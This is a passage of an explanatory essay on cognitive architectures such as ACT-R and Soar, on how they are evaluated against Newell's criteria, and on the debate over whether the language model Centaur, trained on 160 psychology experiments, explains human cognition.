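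Suppose an ACT-R model is multiplying 27 by 32 by the school method and needs 7 × 2. ACT-R compares all its productions with the buffers at once. Two might match, one that starts retrieving the product from memory and one that starts adding sevens. Only one production can fire at a time, so ACT-R adds random noise to each one's utility, a number that reflects how well it has worked before, and fires the one with the highest result. Firing takes 50 milliseconds.

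Utilities change with experience. If a reward R arrives a time Δt after a production fires, its utility changes from U to

U + α[(R − Δt) − U]

where α is the learning rate. With U = 2, R = 10, a delay of one second and α = 0.2, the new utility is 3.4. Productions that lead to success quickly therefore win more often.

Say the production that asks memory wins. The fact that 7 × 2 = 14 is a chunk, an item in declarative memory, and how fast ACT-R can retrieve it depends on its activation. Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood*, give the basic formulas:

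A = ln Σᵢ (t − tᵢ)⁻ᵈ

T = F e⁻ᴬ

Here t is the present time, the tᵢ are the times when the model used the fact, d is the rate of decay, T is the retrieval time and F is a scaling constant. If the model used the fact 100 and 400 seconds ago and d is 0.5, the sum is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15 and A is about −1.9. With F at 0.1 seconds, retrieval takes 0.67 seconds. One more use, 25 seconds ago, would have cut that to 0.29 seconds.

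The product then appears in the retrieval buffer, where another production can respond by writing 4 and noting the carried 1. Excluding the hand movement, the step takes 0.05 + 0.67 + 0.05 = 0.77 seconds.

Full ACT-R models also add noise to this activation and boost facts related to whatever the model is attending to. Chunks that nearly match a request compete too, so the model may occasionally retrieve 7 × 3 = 21 instead. With practice, ACT-R can merge two productions that fire in succession into one that has the retrieved fact built in. The new production takes 50 milliseconds to write 4 and record the carry, without retrieving anything from memory.

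None of these steps needs any intelligence, so the analysis meets Cummins's conditions well. It also gives a reason for the forgetting. Anderson argued that the longer a fact has gone unused, the less likely it is to be needed, and that activation estimates this likelihood.

### Soar and its single way of learning

John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Newell built Soar on the idea that all intelligent behaviour is problem solving. A Soar model has a current state, a goal and a set of operators that change the state. It reaches an impasse when it can't continue, for example because it lacks information about what an operator would do or which of two to choose. It then creates a subgoal of resolving the impasse, which it treats as a new problem.

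A Soar model that knew how to add but not what 7 × 2 is would reach an impasse while multiplying 27 by 32. It might resolve this by adding 7 and 7. Soar would then store a new rule that gives 14 for 7 × 2, so the same impasse would not happen again. Newell and his colleagues called this process chunking. In early versions of Soar, chunking was the only way of learning, and the single long-term memory had no activations or utilities.

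In 1995, Scott Huffman and Laird used chunking to build a version of Soar that learned from English instructions. When told to push a green button, it prompted the instructor for the steps and learned rules from the answers. It also had background knowledge that colour doesn't matter for pushing, from which it inferred that the method applied to buttons in general and not to green things in general.

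Soar is based on a definition of intelligence. Taatgen and Anderson's *Constraints in Cognitive Architectures* describes Newell's ideal of a "knowledge system", which always acts to attain its goals using all the knowledge it has. On this definition, intelligence depends on how well a system uses what it knows, so a mistake made through ignorance isn't a failure of intelligence. This is a proposal at Marr's top level, but a loose one, because it doesn't specify a system's goals or knowledge and so doesn't settle what the system computes.

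The claim that chunking was the only learning mechanism was bold, because a single kind of human learning that chunking couldn't produce would refute it. Soar's developers later added more long-term memories, numerical mechanisms and a module for emotion. Taatgen and Anderson see a conflict that affects every architecture. Adding mechanisms lets it model more phenomena, but also allows more models of each phenomenon, which makes it less impressive when one of them fits.

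### Explaining a limit

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller reported that people can hold only about seven unrelated items in mind. The simplest model, a memory with seven slots, only restates this finding, and it fails in most everyday situations, where the items are related.

ACT-R stores each digit of a list as a separate chunk, and the chunks decay and interfere with one another. The longer the list, the less likely it is that all of them can still be retrieved. ACT-R therefore doesn't need short-term memory slots to produce a limit on how many digits can be recalled. The limit follows from the same activation process that accounts for retrieval times in arithmetic.

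Some readers of the sentence "The evidence examined by the jury was suspicious" at first take "examined" as the main verb, even though evidence can't examine anything. In 1992, Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter attributed this to a small working memory, which had lost the information that evidence is inanimate. A Soar model by Richard Lewis explains the mistake differently. In it, the information is still there, but using it means resolving an impasse, which takes time. When the model has too little time, it uses the usual reading. If Lewis is right, more time at that word should help these readers, which it wouldn't if they had lost the information.

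Both accounts explain a limit on intelligence by a process that the architecture includes for other reasons, which a box labelled "working memory" could not do. This is the best case for Newell's approach, although it does not yet explain the range of things people can do.

### The Newell Test

Newell also listed what a theory of the whole mind should account for. In 2003 Anderson and Christian Lebiere turned twelve of his criteria into the Newell Test and applied it to ACT-R and to "classical connectionism", the simple neural networks that psychologists had used since the 1980s.

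| Criterion | What the theory has to do | Connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Compute anything in principle, but with failures | Mixed | Better |
| Real time | Respond as fast as people, given its own timing assumptions | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behaviour | Behave in ways that would be useful in the real world | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | Keep working as its knowledge grows | Worse | Mixed |
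| Dynamic behaviour | Cope with a changing environment | Mixed | Better |
| Knowledge integration | Produce everyday inferences, analogies and metaphors | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | Be ready to take a language test | Better | Worse |
| Consciousness | Explain what phenomena such as implicit memory are for | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Produce the variety of human learning | Better | Better |
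| Development | Account for how abilities develop in children | Better | Worse |
| Evolution | Relate to human evolution and to other species | Worst | Worst |
| Brain | Map its components onto brain processes | Best | Worse |

The grades compare a theory's performance on each criterion only with its own performance on the others. Each theory had to receive one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst", so neither could pass or fail. ACT-R's "best" for real time means that timing is its strongest point, and does not show that it beats connectionism there. Anderson and Lebiere chose this scheme because they wanted to show where each theory needed work, and didn't think it would be credible to judge a contest between their own theory and someone else's.

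Their reasons for the grades are more informative. ACT-R assigns a time to every step in a model, and undergraduates in their classes had built models that predicted people's response times without adjusting any parameters. But ACT-R models used little knowledge. The largest attempt had more than 400,000 chunks, and nobody had analysed it properly. Anderson and Lebiere also said that connectionist models were hardly ready to take the SAT, the American college entrance test. Large language models, which are neural networks of a different design, have long since made that remark out of date.

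Anderson and Lebiere substantially changed one of Newell's criteria. Newell had asked for a mind that uses "symbols and abstractions", which ACT-R and Soar do by design. They objected that this criterion described a mechanism while the others described abilities, and asked instead whether a theory could combine different pieces of knowledge. This was an improvement, because the original wording would have rewarded some theories for their parts rather than for what those parts enabled them to do.

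### What does an architecture rule out?

Prasad Tadepalli, a computer scientist who commented on the test, argued that it evaluates the wrong kind of thing, because an architecture is more like a programming language than a theory. Programmers can write any algorithm in any general-purpose language, so a program that works well is no evidence for the language it is written in. He thought that a successful ACT-R model is likewise evidence for the model's algorithm but provides little evidence about ACT-R.

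His example was a model of how children learn the English past tense. Many children say "broke", later switch to "breaked", and eventually return to "broke". In Niels Taatgen and Anderson's ACT-R model, a child first recalls past tenses one by one or copies the pattern of another verb. The copying gradually turns into a production rule that adds "-ed". The model applies this rule too often at first, until the irregular forms have built up enough activation to compete with it. The model learns without anyone correcting it. It also explains why irregular verbs tend to be common, since a rare irregular form would never gain enough activation to survive.

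Tadepalli replied that any system learning from noisy data needs many examples to learn an exception, so we should expect irregular verbs to be common whatever the architecture. That seems right about this one finding, but he didn't show that every learning system would also produce, without any correction, the sudden start and slow end of the "breaked" stage. Anderson and Lebiere pointed to these further results in their reply. They also admitted that the model assumes irregular forms are quicker to say, and that ACT-R had no theory of speech from which to derive this.

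Taatgen wanted a stricter test, in which each criterion would also cover what a theory rules out. A theory of learning, for instance, should rule out learning things that people can't learn. Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler had similarly argued in 2000 that a psychological model's good fit to data is unimpressive if the model could have fitted the opposite result just as well.

In *Computational and Explanatory Power of Cognitive Architectures*, Schultheis tried in 2009 to find out what ACT-R forbids. He started with what it can compute, by building a universal Turing machine in it. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, and a universal one can carry out any computation that any computer can. His had four states and six symbols. Each cell of the tape was a chunk in declarative memory that recorded its symbol and its neighbours, and the goal buffer held the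 current cell and state. For each of the 24 combinations of state and symbol, he wrote four productions to change the symbol and move to the next cell. The machine worked, which showed that ACT-R can compute anything computable.

He also built a counter machine, which needs only two stored numbers and three instructions to be universal. That model is weaker evidence because its productions pass the arithmetic to the programming language ACT-R is written in.

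Being universal doesn't refute ACT-R. Newell thought that a theory of the mind had to be universal, and a person with enough paper can also follow a Turing machine's instructions. Schultheis accepted this but objected that a modeller can make ACT-R do the same task at many speeds other than people's. This is possible because ACT-R can run many different universal machines, which take very different times to compute the same function.

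But people also have fast and slow methods for the same task. Someone can multiply 27 by 32 the way it's taught in school or add up thirty-two 27s, and a theory that made either impossible would be false. ACT-R doesn't predict which method a given person will use. That depends on what the person has learned, which the modeller usually supplies.

A better objection to the Turing machine is that it keeps a whole tape in memory and never loses a cell, which no person could do. If retrieval went wrong only once in a hundred steps, the chance of completing a thousand steps without an error would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. With realistic noise and forgetting, ACT-R breaks down in human ways. On the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, both ACT-R models and people go wrong at the points where they have to recall several goals. But the modeller chooses the settings that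 control noise and forgetting. Schultheis counted about 50 parameters in ACT-R, with general recommendations for only a few.

Anderson and Lebiere had already listed some things that ACT-R can't do. It can't press a button within 100 milliseconds of seeing a light, remember a long list of digits read out at one per second without special training, or do mental addition and multiplication together as fast as either alone. People can't do these things either, but each of these limits could have turned out to be wrong about people. The comparison with a programming language therefore goes too far, because a programming language implies nothing about how long a person takes to press a button.

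### Who gets the credit?

Richard Young proposed a way to decide how much of a model's success is due to its architecture. He and Andrew Howes had divided a model into the architecture and an increment, which is everything the modeller adds for the task. Young called an increment compliant if it leaves the architecture to determine most of the processing and intervenes only occasionally. Other increments override the architecture's tendencies to force a particular behaviour. When the increment is compliant, much of the credit or blame for how well the model predicts people's behaviour belongs to the architecture. When it isn't, the credit or blame belongs mostly to the modeller.

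Young also suggested judging architectures by what they make easy instead of by their universality. A good architecture should need only additions that fit its design to do tasks people find easy, and should have to be forced to do tasks they find hard.

A model of menu search shows how credit can be divided between an architecture and the people who use it. Anthony Hornof and David Kieras built the model in 1997 in EPIC, an architecture with detailed modules for the eyes and hands. Their first version looked at each menu item and decided whether it was the right one before moving on. It took 4 seconds to find an item in tenth place, while people took about 1.6. The second version moved its eyes to the next item while still deciding about the last one, and its times were much closer to people's. EPIC gets the credit for ruling out the first version, because its times for eye movements and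 decisions were fixed in advance, but little for the second, because Hornof and Kieras had to think of the overlapping strategy themselves.

Schultheis rejected compliancy as a defence of ACT-R. He argued that nobody had clearly defined which models go against the architecture, and that the architecture itself should prevent bad models without a code of conduct for modellers. Anderson and Lebiere thought compliancy was better than their own criterion, but agreed that Young hadn't defined what makes one model more compliant than another.

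A more practical way to limit the modeller's freedom is to make the model learn the task. In some ACT-R models, the instructions for a task are stored in declarative memory, and general productions retrieve and follow them one at a time. At first this is slow and error-prone, as it is for people. With practice, the instructions turn into specialised productions and the model speeds up. Taatgen and Anderson point out that this excludes any expert model that ACT-R couldn't have learned, and any whose learning curve differs from people's. The modeller still has to translate the instructions into chunks, because these models can't read English, but she no longer writes the expert's skills.

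### A theory that keeps changing

Richard Cooper argued in 2007 that we shouldn't expect one failed prediction to refute an architecture. He drew on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought that a scientific research programme has a hard core of assumptions that scientists don't give up and a protective belt that they can revise. A programme is progressive if its revisions let it account for more than before. ACT-R's hard core includes the distinction between facts and skills, which Anderson has kept since 1976. The formula for choosing a production is part of the belt.

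Anderson and Lebiere took a similar view. They recalled a remark by Herbert Simon, Newell's long-time collaborator, that it is more useful to ask how a theory is wrong and how to improve it than to ask only whether it is wrong.

Lakatos's standard, though, requires researchers to check that the revised theory still explains what the old one did. Schultheis found that ACT-R modellers rarely did this. He reviewed 35 papers presenting ACT-R models from 2007 and 2008, and 17 of them had considerably changed the protective belt, for example by adding a module. Some still used older versions of ACT-R. It was therefore unclear how many of the published successes any single version could reproduce.

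This problem is more damaging than the one about Turing machines. Newell argued for architectures on the grounds that the same memory and speeds would have to serve for every task. If modellers change the system in half of their papers, they are back to having a separate theory for each task, though the theories share a common core. That core may still be right, but the published models can't all count as evidence for one system.

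Other architectures have this problem too. Kotseruba and Tsotsos examined 84 of them and often couldn't tell whether an ability came from the architecture or from something its developers had added for one application. Rosenbloom, looking back on more than forty years of building architectures, describes most of the work as exploration and says that the hypotheses behind it often start out vague. Exploration is a fine way to find ideas, but someone then has to test them.

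Better statistics would help. Stocco and colleagues looked at 15 recent journal papers on ACT-R and found that none had used likelihood, the probability that a model with given parameters would produce the observed data. Most ACT-R modellers report correlations or average errors. Likelihood would allow them to compare models with standard measures such as Akaike's information criterion,

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

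where L is the model's highest likelihood and k is the number of parameters fitted to the data. Lower scores are better, so an extra parameter has to improve the fit enough to pay for itself. But this penalty covers only numerical parameters. A modeller who writes ten more productions to get a better fit pays nothing for them.

### From the architecture to the brain

Marr complained that Newell and Simon's early models of problem solving imitated people without helping anyone to understand them. In *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*, Cooper and Peebles (2015) answer that an architecture can connect Marr's three levels. They point out that Marr divided vision into stages and asked what each one computed, rather than giving a single top-level account of vision as a whole. An architecture does the same for the rest of the mind.

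They argue that theories that stay at the top level are hard to test, because such theories don't predict anyone's behaviour until something is added. Cooper, Peter Yule and John Fox showed this in 2003 with a task in which people learned to diagnose imaginary patients by asking about their symptoms. They built three models on quite different principles. One updated probabilities by Bayes' rule, one learned associations and one tested hypotheses. Once they added suitable biases, noise or forgetting to each, all three reproduced the main effects in people's behaviour. If an architecture had fixed the forgetting and noise beforehand, there would have been less room to adjust the models to give similar results.

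ACT-R's memory is also linked to the top level. A chunk's activation before retrieval depends on how often and how recently the model has used it, and serves as a prior estimate of how likely the chunk is to be useful. The current context then adjusts this estimate, roughly as Bayes' rule would.

Anderson and his colleagues have linked ACT-R to the brain by matching five of its modules to brain regions, and their model of children learning algebra predicted how activity in these regions would change with practice. Brain scans have also changed the theory. ACT-R once had a single buffer for the current goal and the state of the problem, such as a half-finished equation. Anderson split it in two after scans showed activity related to the goal in the anterior cingulate, near the front of the brain, and activity related to the state of the problem in a parietal region further back.

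That is the kind of correction Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement calls for, since the model's parts now correspond better to parts of the brain. But the scans show only that a region is active when ACT-R uses a buffer, not that the region does what the buffer does. Cooper and Peebles also acknowledge that many brain regions still have no ACT-R module.

In 2017 Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom combined what ACT-R, Soar and a newer architecture called Sigma have in common into the Common Model of Cognition. It describes the memories and other components that a humanlike mind needs, but it is not a runnable program. In 2021 a team led by Andrea Stocco tested the model by using it to predict how functional circuits in the human brain would be connected. Rosenbloom (2025), in *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*, reports that the model's predictions were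 more accurate than those of standard models from neuroscience.

This result avoids the main objection to ACT-R models. Nobody had written any productions or added any knowledge for the task, so the result can only be due to the architecture. But the test measured only relative accuracy, and the best of several models may still be a poor one. It also concerned which parts communicate, not what they do. Since the Common Model contains only what its parent architectures agree on, the test can't show whether ACT-R or Soar is right where they differ, for instance about how people learn.

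### Architectures and language models

In the same paper, Rosenbloom mainly compares cognitive architectures with generative models, especially large language models. He compares them first as bare architectures and then as complete systems with all their knowledge, and an advantage that one has in the first comparison often belongs to the other in the second.

As bare architectures, Soar and ACT-R have more of the mechanisms that a mind seems to need than generative architectures do. They have several kinds of memory, can learn while they work, and in some cases can reflect on their own problem solving. Rosenbloom finds that generative architectures lack continuous learning and reflection, though he counts generating intermediate steps before an answer as a limited form of reflection. Kelly and colleagues' experiment with Gemini 4 Carbon showed that a newer model can rely heavily on such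 steps in mathematical and rule-following tasks. But generative architectures are simpler, and a few equations can describe them.

Once the knowledge is included, a single language model can do far more than any single Soar or ACT-R model. But people can't read a language model's knowledge, as they usually can with a cognitive model's. Rosenbloom sees the same drawback in Centaur, a language model further trained on the results of 160 psychological experiments. He adds that if researchers could explain a trained network in readable terms, they would have "a cognitive theory of the generative theory".

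Language models do many different tasks, though nobody designed them with a production system or a separate store of facts. So a machine doesn't need an architecture like ACT-R's to have broad abilities, which also counts against one reading of Newell's programme. People may still have such an architecture, and the evidence from timing, forgetting and brain scans bears on that narrower claim.

An ACT-R model typically does only one task, using knowledge that someone wrote or selected for it. A good ACT-R model of multiplication explains how a person might multiply, and the architecture explains why she has similar limits when she multiplies and when she learns lists. Neither explains how she learned enough to cook, argue and read a balance sheet as well. Some researchers have worked on this problem directly. Dario Salvucci has built "supermodels" that use one system for several different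 domains, and Kevin Gluck and Laird have brought together work on systems that learn a variety of tasks from a human teacher. Rosenbloom regards these as exceptions, and thinks that no theory of either kind has yet produced a single system that closely matches human behaviour across a broad range of domains.

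## Does predicting human behaviour across many tasks explain it?

The developers of ACT-R and Soar started with theories of how the mind works and have struggled to cover many tasks with one system. A team led by Marcel Binz at the research centre Helmholtz Munich started with the tasks. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presented Centaur, a single language model that predicts people's choices in a wide range of psychological experiments. Nobody built a theory of memory or decision-making into Centaur, but it predicts these choices better than nearly all the specialised models that contain such theories, so psychologists have argued about whether it explains anything.

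### Training on 160 experiments

Binz and colleagues first rewrote 160 experiments as text by hand. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Each entry covers one person's whole session. In an experiment about planting trees, for example, the text gives the instructions and then describes, for each trial, which tree the person saw, which key she pressed and how many points she got.

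The team then took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights that Meta had trained on general text, and fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a narrower dataset. They kept Llama's own weights fixed and added a small number of adjustable ones. Where a layer used to multiply its input X by a matrix of weights W, it now computes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

L₁ has only eight columns and L₂ only eight rows, so they contain few numbers. α scales their effect. The added weights total about 105 million, or 0.15% of the number in the original model. Training adjusted them to make the human responses in the text more probable, and took about five days on one graphics processor.

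To test Centaur, the team held back 10% of the participants in each experiment. Centaur reads a session up to a given point and assigns a probability to each possible next response. Its score for each choice is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the person's response, so lower scores are better. Giving each of two options a probability of 0.5 results in a score of 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised model |
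|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It beat them in all but one of the experiments that had a specialised model. The comparison was somewhat unfair to these models because each had to use one set of parameters for everybody, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately.

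Binz and colleagues think that a model that can predict behaviour in any domain is an important step towards the unified theory that Newell wanted. They cite an old proposal for a "cognitive decathlon", in which rival models would compete across ten experiments, and say that Centaur has won the equivalent of sixteen such decathlons. Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur was the first model to do all these types of task just as a human subject would.

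### What do the predictions depend on?

Centaur's input includes every key the person has pressed so far, and people's earlier key presses partly predict their later ones. Suppose someone choosing between two options repeats her previous choice on 80% of trials. A model that used only this repetition rate, and no information about the task, would have an average negative log-likelihood of −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 0.50, which is much better than the 0.69 for random guessing.

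In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in a person's past choices. Centaur beat specialised models even when the text described no task, but did worse than them on other tasks when the past choices were removed. Similarly, Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict each response in two experiments without seeing the person's other responses, and it matched the specialised models but did not beat them.

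Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one version they deleted the instructions but kept the description of each trial. In another they deleted everything except the person's choices. In a third they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J.

Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when it had no instructions or had been told to output J. With only the list of choices, it beat them on two of the four. It did best with the original text, so it uses some information besides the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

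The instruction to output J is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The rest of the text showed a person who was also pressing other keys, and the team had trained Centaur to predict what such a person does next. A reader who understood the instruction perfectly might still ignore it when making that prediction. The version containing only the choices is stronger evidence, because it shows that a model can predict behaviour in a task better than a psychological theory does, without any information about what the task is. Predicting better than the theory is therefore poor evidence that a model has captured how people think about the task.

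### Predicting a choice and producing a session

A forecaster who always says that tomorrow's weather will be like today's is often right. But if we used her rule to simulate a year, starting from a sunny day, every day would be sunny.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues tested Centaur for this weakness in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025). In one of their tasks, a player chooses between two slot machines, one of which pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 trials the odds swap. A rule that mostly repeats the player's previous choice predicts a sensible player well, except around the swap, but it never adapts to the swap when it plays by itself.

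Centaur predicted choices in this task better than Llama did. But when Centaur played alone, it switched machines only weakly after the swap, and in some runs it stayed with the original machine to the end. Llama's own play looked more like that of a player who learns. A simple learning formula, not people, generated the choices to be predicted, so the comparison was with an idealised player. Real people do switch machines some trials after the odds change, though, so the runs in which Centaur never switched are unlike human play.

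Namazova and colleagues also used the horizon task, in which people have either one or six free choices between two slot machines. People explore more when they have six, because they can still use what they learn. The team found no such effect when Centaur played alone. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur behaved much more like people on the same task, earning 54.1 points on average to their 52.8 and exploring uncertain options about as much. They measured average reward and a fitted exploration parameter, while Namazova and colleagues measured how often Centaur chose the better machine at each stage. A player can earn a normal average without changing strategy as the end approaches, so both results may be right. Running both analyses on the same simulated sessions would help settle this.

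Centaur did worst on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Psych-101 doesn't include. People have to sort cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, that changes without warning. Playing alone, Centaur made far more errors than people do, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

Namazova and colleagues point out that a simulator can be useful without explaining anything. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system, predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. But a model that keeps playing the wrong slot machine has a more basic problem as an account of the mind, because it lacks whatever makes people switch machines.

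### What does Centaur rule out?

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) object that nobody had put Centaur through severe tests, which a wrong model would probably fail. In their own simple tests, according to *Science* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven, and it could be prompted to respond in one millisecond. ACT-R can't do either. Bowers and colleagues conclude that the most basic limits of human cognition don't constrain Centaur.

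Binz and colleagues did report a success with response times. People generally take longer to choose when they are less certain, so the team estimated response times from the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions. Their statistical model accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 77% when they used the specialised models' uncertainty. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, reply that this result restates Centaur's success at predicting choices, because the uncertainty is calculated from the same probabilities Centaur assigns to those choices. Centaur itself doesn't slow down on choices that people find hard.

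Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), who include the cognitive-architecture researchers Lebiere and Stocco, make a broader objection in *Not Even Wrong*. They argue that Centaur's training would have produced a good fit to almost any data with some regularity, including data from imaginary people whose memories became clearer the longer they went unused. ACT-R could not fit such data, because its unused facts fade. Orr and colleagues therefore call Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition".

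This objection applies to the training method more than to the finished model. Once trained, Centaur makes definite predictions, and some are wrong, as in the card-sorting test. But when it is right, we learn only that people's behaviour has a pattern a large network can pick up, not why they behave that way, since a network trained on the opposite pattern would have picked that up too.

In their 2024 preprint *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues said that their model, also called Centaur, was the first to satisfy most of Newell's criteria for a theory of the mind. Orr and colleagues disagree. They accept that Centaur has vast knowledge and uses language, but say that it fails many of the other criteria or leaves them unspecified. For example, Centaur is built on a transformer, a type of network that can learn almost anything during training, but Centaur's weights are fixed afterwards, so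 it can't acquire a lasting skill by practising. It also implies nothing about how long any mental process takes.

### Grading a model's mechanism

Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to an analogue and a digital clock, which can show the same time although they work differently. Da Pelo and colleagues try to measure this kind of difference with a framework called LAPITHS. It uses a scoring scheme called the Minimal Cognitive Grid, which team member Antonio Lieto proposed in 2021. The overall score is a weighted average of three dimensions.

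| Dimension | What it measures | Weight | Centaur's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional/structural ratio | Whether the model has the mechanisms that theories of the task call for, or only reproduces their effects | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Generality | How wide a range of abilities it covers, including vision and movement | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Performance match | How closely its accuracy, errors and response times match people's | 0.25 | 0.96 |
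| Overall | | | 0.42 |

Da Pelo and colleagues applied the grid to the two-step task, a game about looking for treasure in space. The player chooses one of two spaceships, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. She then chooses one of two aliens there, who may give her treasure. Suppose ship A takes her to the planet it rarely visits, and she finds treasure. A player who repeats whatever led to treasure will choose ship A again, while one who uses the odds to plan will choose ship B, because it usually goes to the planet where the treasure was. People do both to varying degrees. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur play on its own, its simulated players also ranged from pure repeaters to pure planners.

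This earned Centaur full marks for its pattern of errors. For the functional/structural ratio, however, Da Pelo and colleagues set four requirements for a mind playing this game: it should update its estimates after each reward, plan by combining the odds of each flight with the value of each planet, remember earlier events, and be able to hold only a few of them in memory. They judged that Centaur meets only the third, remembering earlier events, which has a weight of 1/6. If S is the total weight of the requirements that a model meets, the ratio is (1 − S)/(S + 0.01). For Centaur it is 4.7, which they convert to 0.17 on a scale where 1 is best.

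They based the other three judgements on Centaur's design. Its weights don't change during a game, for instance, and nobody gave it an explicit table of flight odds. But a network with fixed weights might still update estimates in its activations as it reads about new trials, and might represent the odds there too. To find out, someone would have to look inside Centaur, which Binz and colleagues say they hope to do.

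Changing a single yes-or-no judgement would change the overall score a lot. If Centaur turned out to plan with the odds, S would rise to 1/2 and the overall score to about 0.59. Da Pelo and colleagues got overall scores from 0.32 to 0.51 when they varied the weights by 30%, but they didn't vary the judgements. The grid is more useful as a checklist of what to look for in a model than as a measurement.

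They also tested whether five language models that had not trained on Psych-101, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could match Centaur at predicting 300 human decisions in the two-step task. Their scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.58 (lower is better), not far behind Centaur's 0.51 and better than the specialised model's 0.61.

But these models had access to a file showing which aliens would give treasure on the current trial, which no human player could know before choosing. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information, the scores of the two models they retested worsened to 0.67 and 0.69, about the same as tossing a coin. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary language models can predict people as well as Centaur can. It does illustrate how little we can learn about a mechanism from a good score, since a model came within 0.03 of Centaur while using answers that people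 don't have when they choose.

### Matching brain scans

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal activity with brain scans of 94 people playing the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a weighted sum of Centaur's activity to part of the scan data and used it to predict the rest. Centaur's activity gave better predictions than Llama's, so they concluded that fine-tuning had made the model's representations more like human brain activity.

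Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that such matches are easy to get. They asked general language models to write an activity level for each of 14 brain regions after every decision. The models' answers correlated strongly with the real scans, at 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas Centaur's highest correlation was about 0.37.

Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures measure different things. Their figure compares regions within a single decision, and their instructions included an example of a typical pattern. If some regions are always more active than others, a model could score well by copying the example every time. Copying would have failed in the original study, which tested whether Centaur could predict changes within each region.

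The original study gives a better reason for caution. Centaur's predictions were most accurate for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the one people used to press the buttons. Binz and colleagues suggest that this may be because Centaur is good at predicting which button people press. If so, the match in that region is further evidence that Centaur predicts choices, but it tells us little about how people make them.

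### From a prediction to a readable model

Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, told The New York Times that prediction was "a red herring" because the team had not used a theory of cognition to build Centaur. Binz and colleagues say the next step is to turn Centaur into a unified theory, and their paper includes a case study of how a good predictor can help researchers find an explanation.

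In the case study's experiment, people chose between two products. Four experts, whose reliability ranged from 60% to 90%, had rated each product good or bad. Psychologists had considered three strategies. People might count the good ratings, follow the most reliable expert who rated the two products differently, or add up the ratings weighted by reliability.

Binz and colleagues gave people's choices to another language model, DeepSeek-R1, and prompted it to explain them. In its proposed explanation, people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. The team turned this into a formal model, which fitted the data better than the three older models. But its AIC was 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur (lower is better).

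When a simple model fails to predict a choice, the person may have been careless, or the model may be missing something. If Centaur predicts the same choice, carelessness is less likely. The team therefore looked at the choices that Centaur predicted much better than the simple model did. In all of them, people chose the product with fewer good ratings but the support of a more reliable expert.

This suggested that people don't save the best expert for ties. The team replaced the strict rule with a blend, in which a product's value is

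V = σ(x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.25x₃ + 0.125x₄) + (1 − σ)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)

Here x₁ is 1 if the most reliable expert rated the product good and 0 otherwise, x₂ is the same for the next expert, and so on. The number σ, between 0 and 1, differs from person to person. Suppose experts 1 and 4 like product A, while experts 2, 3 and 4 like product B. The strict rule favours B because it has three good ratings and A has two. The blend favours A for anyone whose σ is above 0.8. The blend's AIC was 71.7, about as good as Centaur's, and a reader can see how it works.

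Centaur picked out choices worth a closer look, and the researchers found the pattern and wrote the formula. Centaur doesn't have to work like a mind to be useful in this way, so most objections to it as a theory don't apply here. The method could still mislead researchers if Centaur predicted a choice from someone's habit of pressing a particular key, because they would then look for a pattern in the ratings that wasn't there.

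The new formula also leaves open what people are doing in their heads. Binz and colleagues take it to show that people combine two simple strategies and don't weight and add the ratings. But the formula can be rearranged as

V = x₁ + (1 − 0.5σ)x₂ + (1 − 0.75σ)x₃ + (1 − 0.875σ)x₄

This is a weighted sum that gives less reliable experts less weight. The older weighting model fixed its weights at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so its poor fit is evidence against those weights, not against weighting in general. Someone who blends two strategies and someone who weights and adds would make the same choices for every pair of products, so data on choices alone could not distinguish them. Researchers would need other evidence, such as the order in which people look at the ratings.

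## Does brain wiring explain the general factor in intelligence tests?

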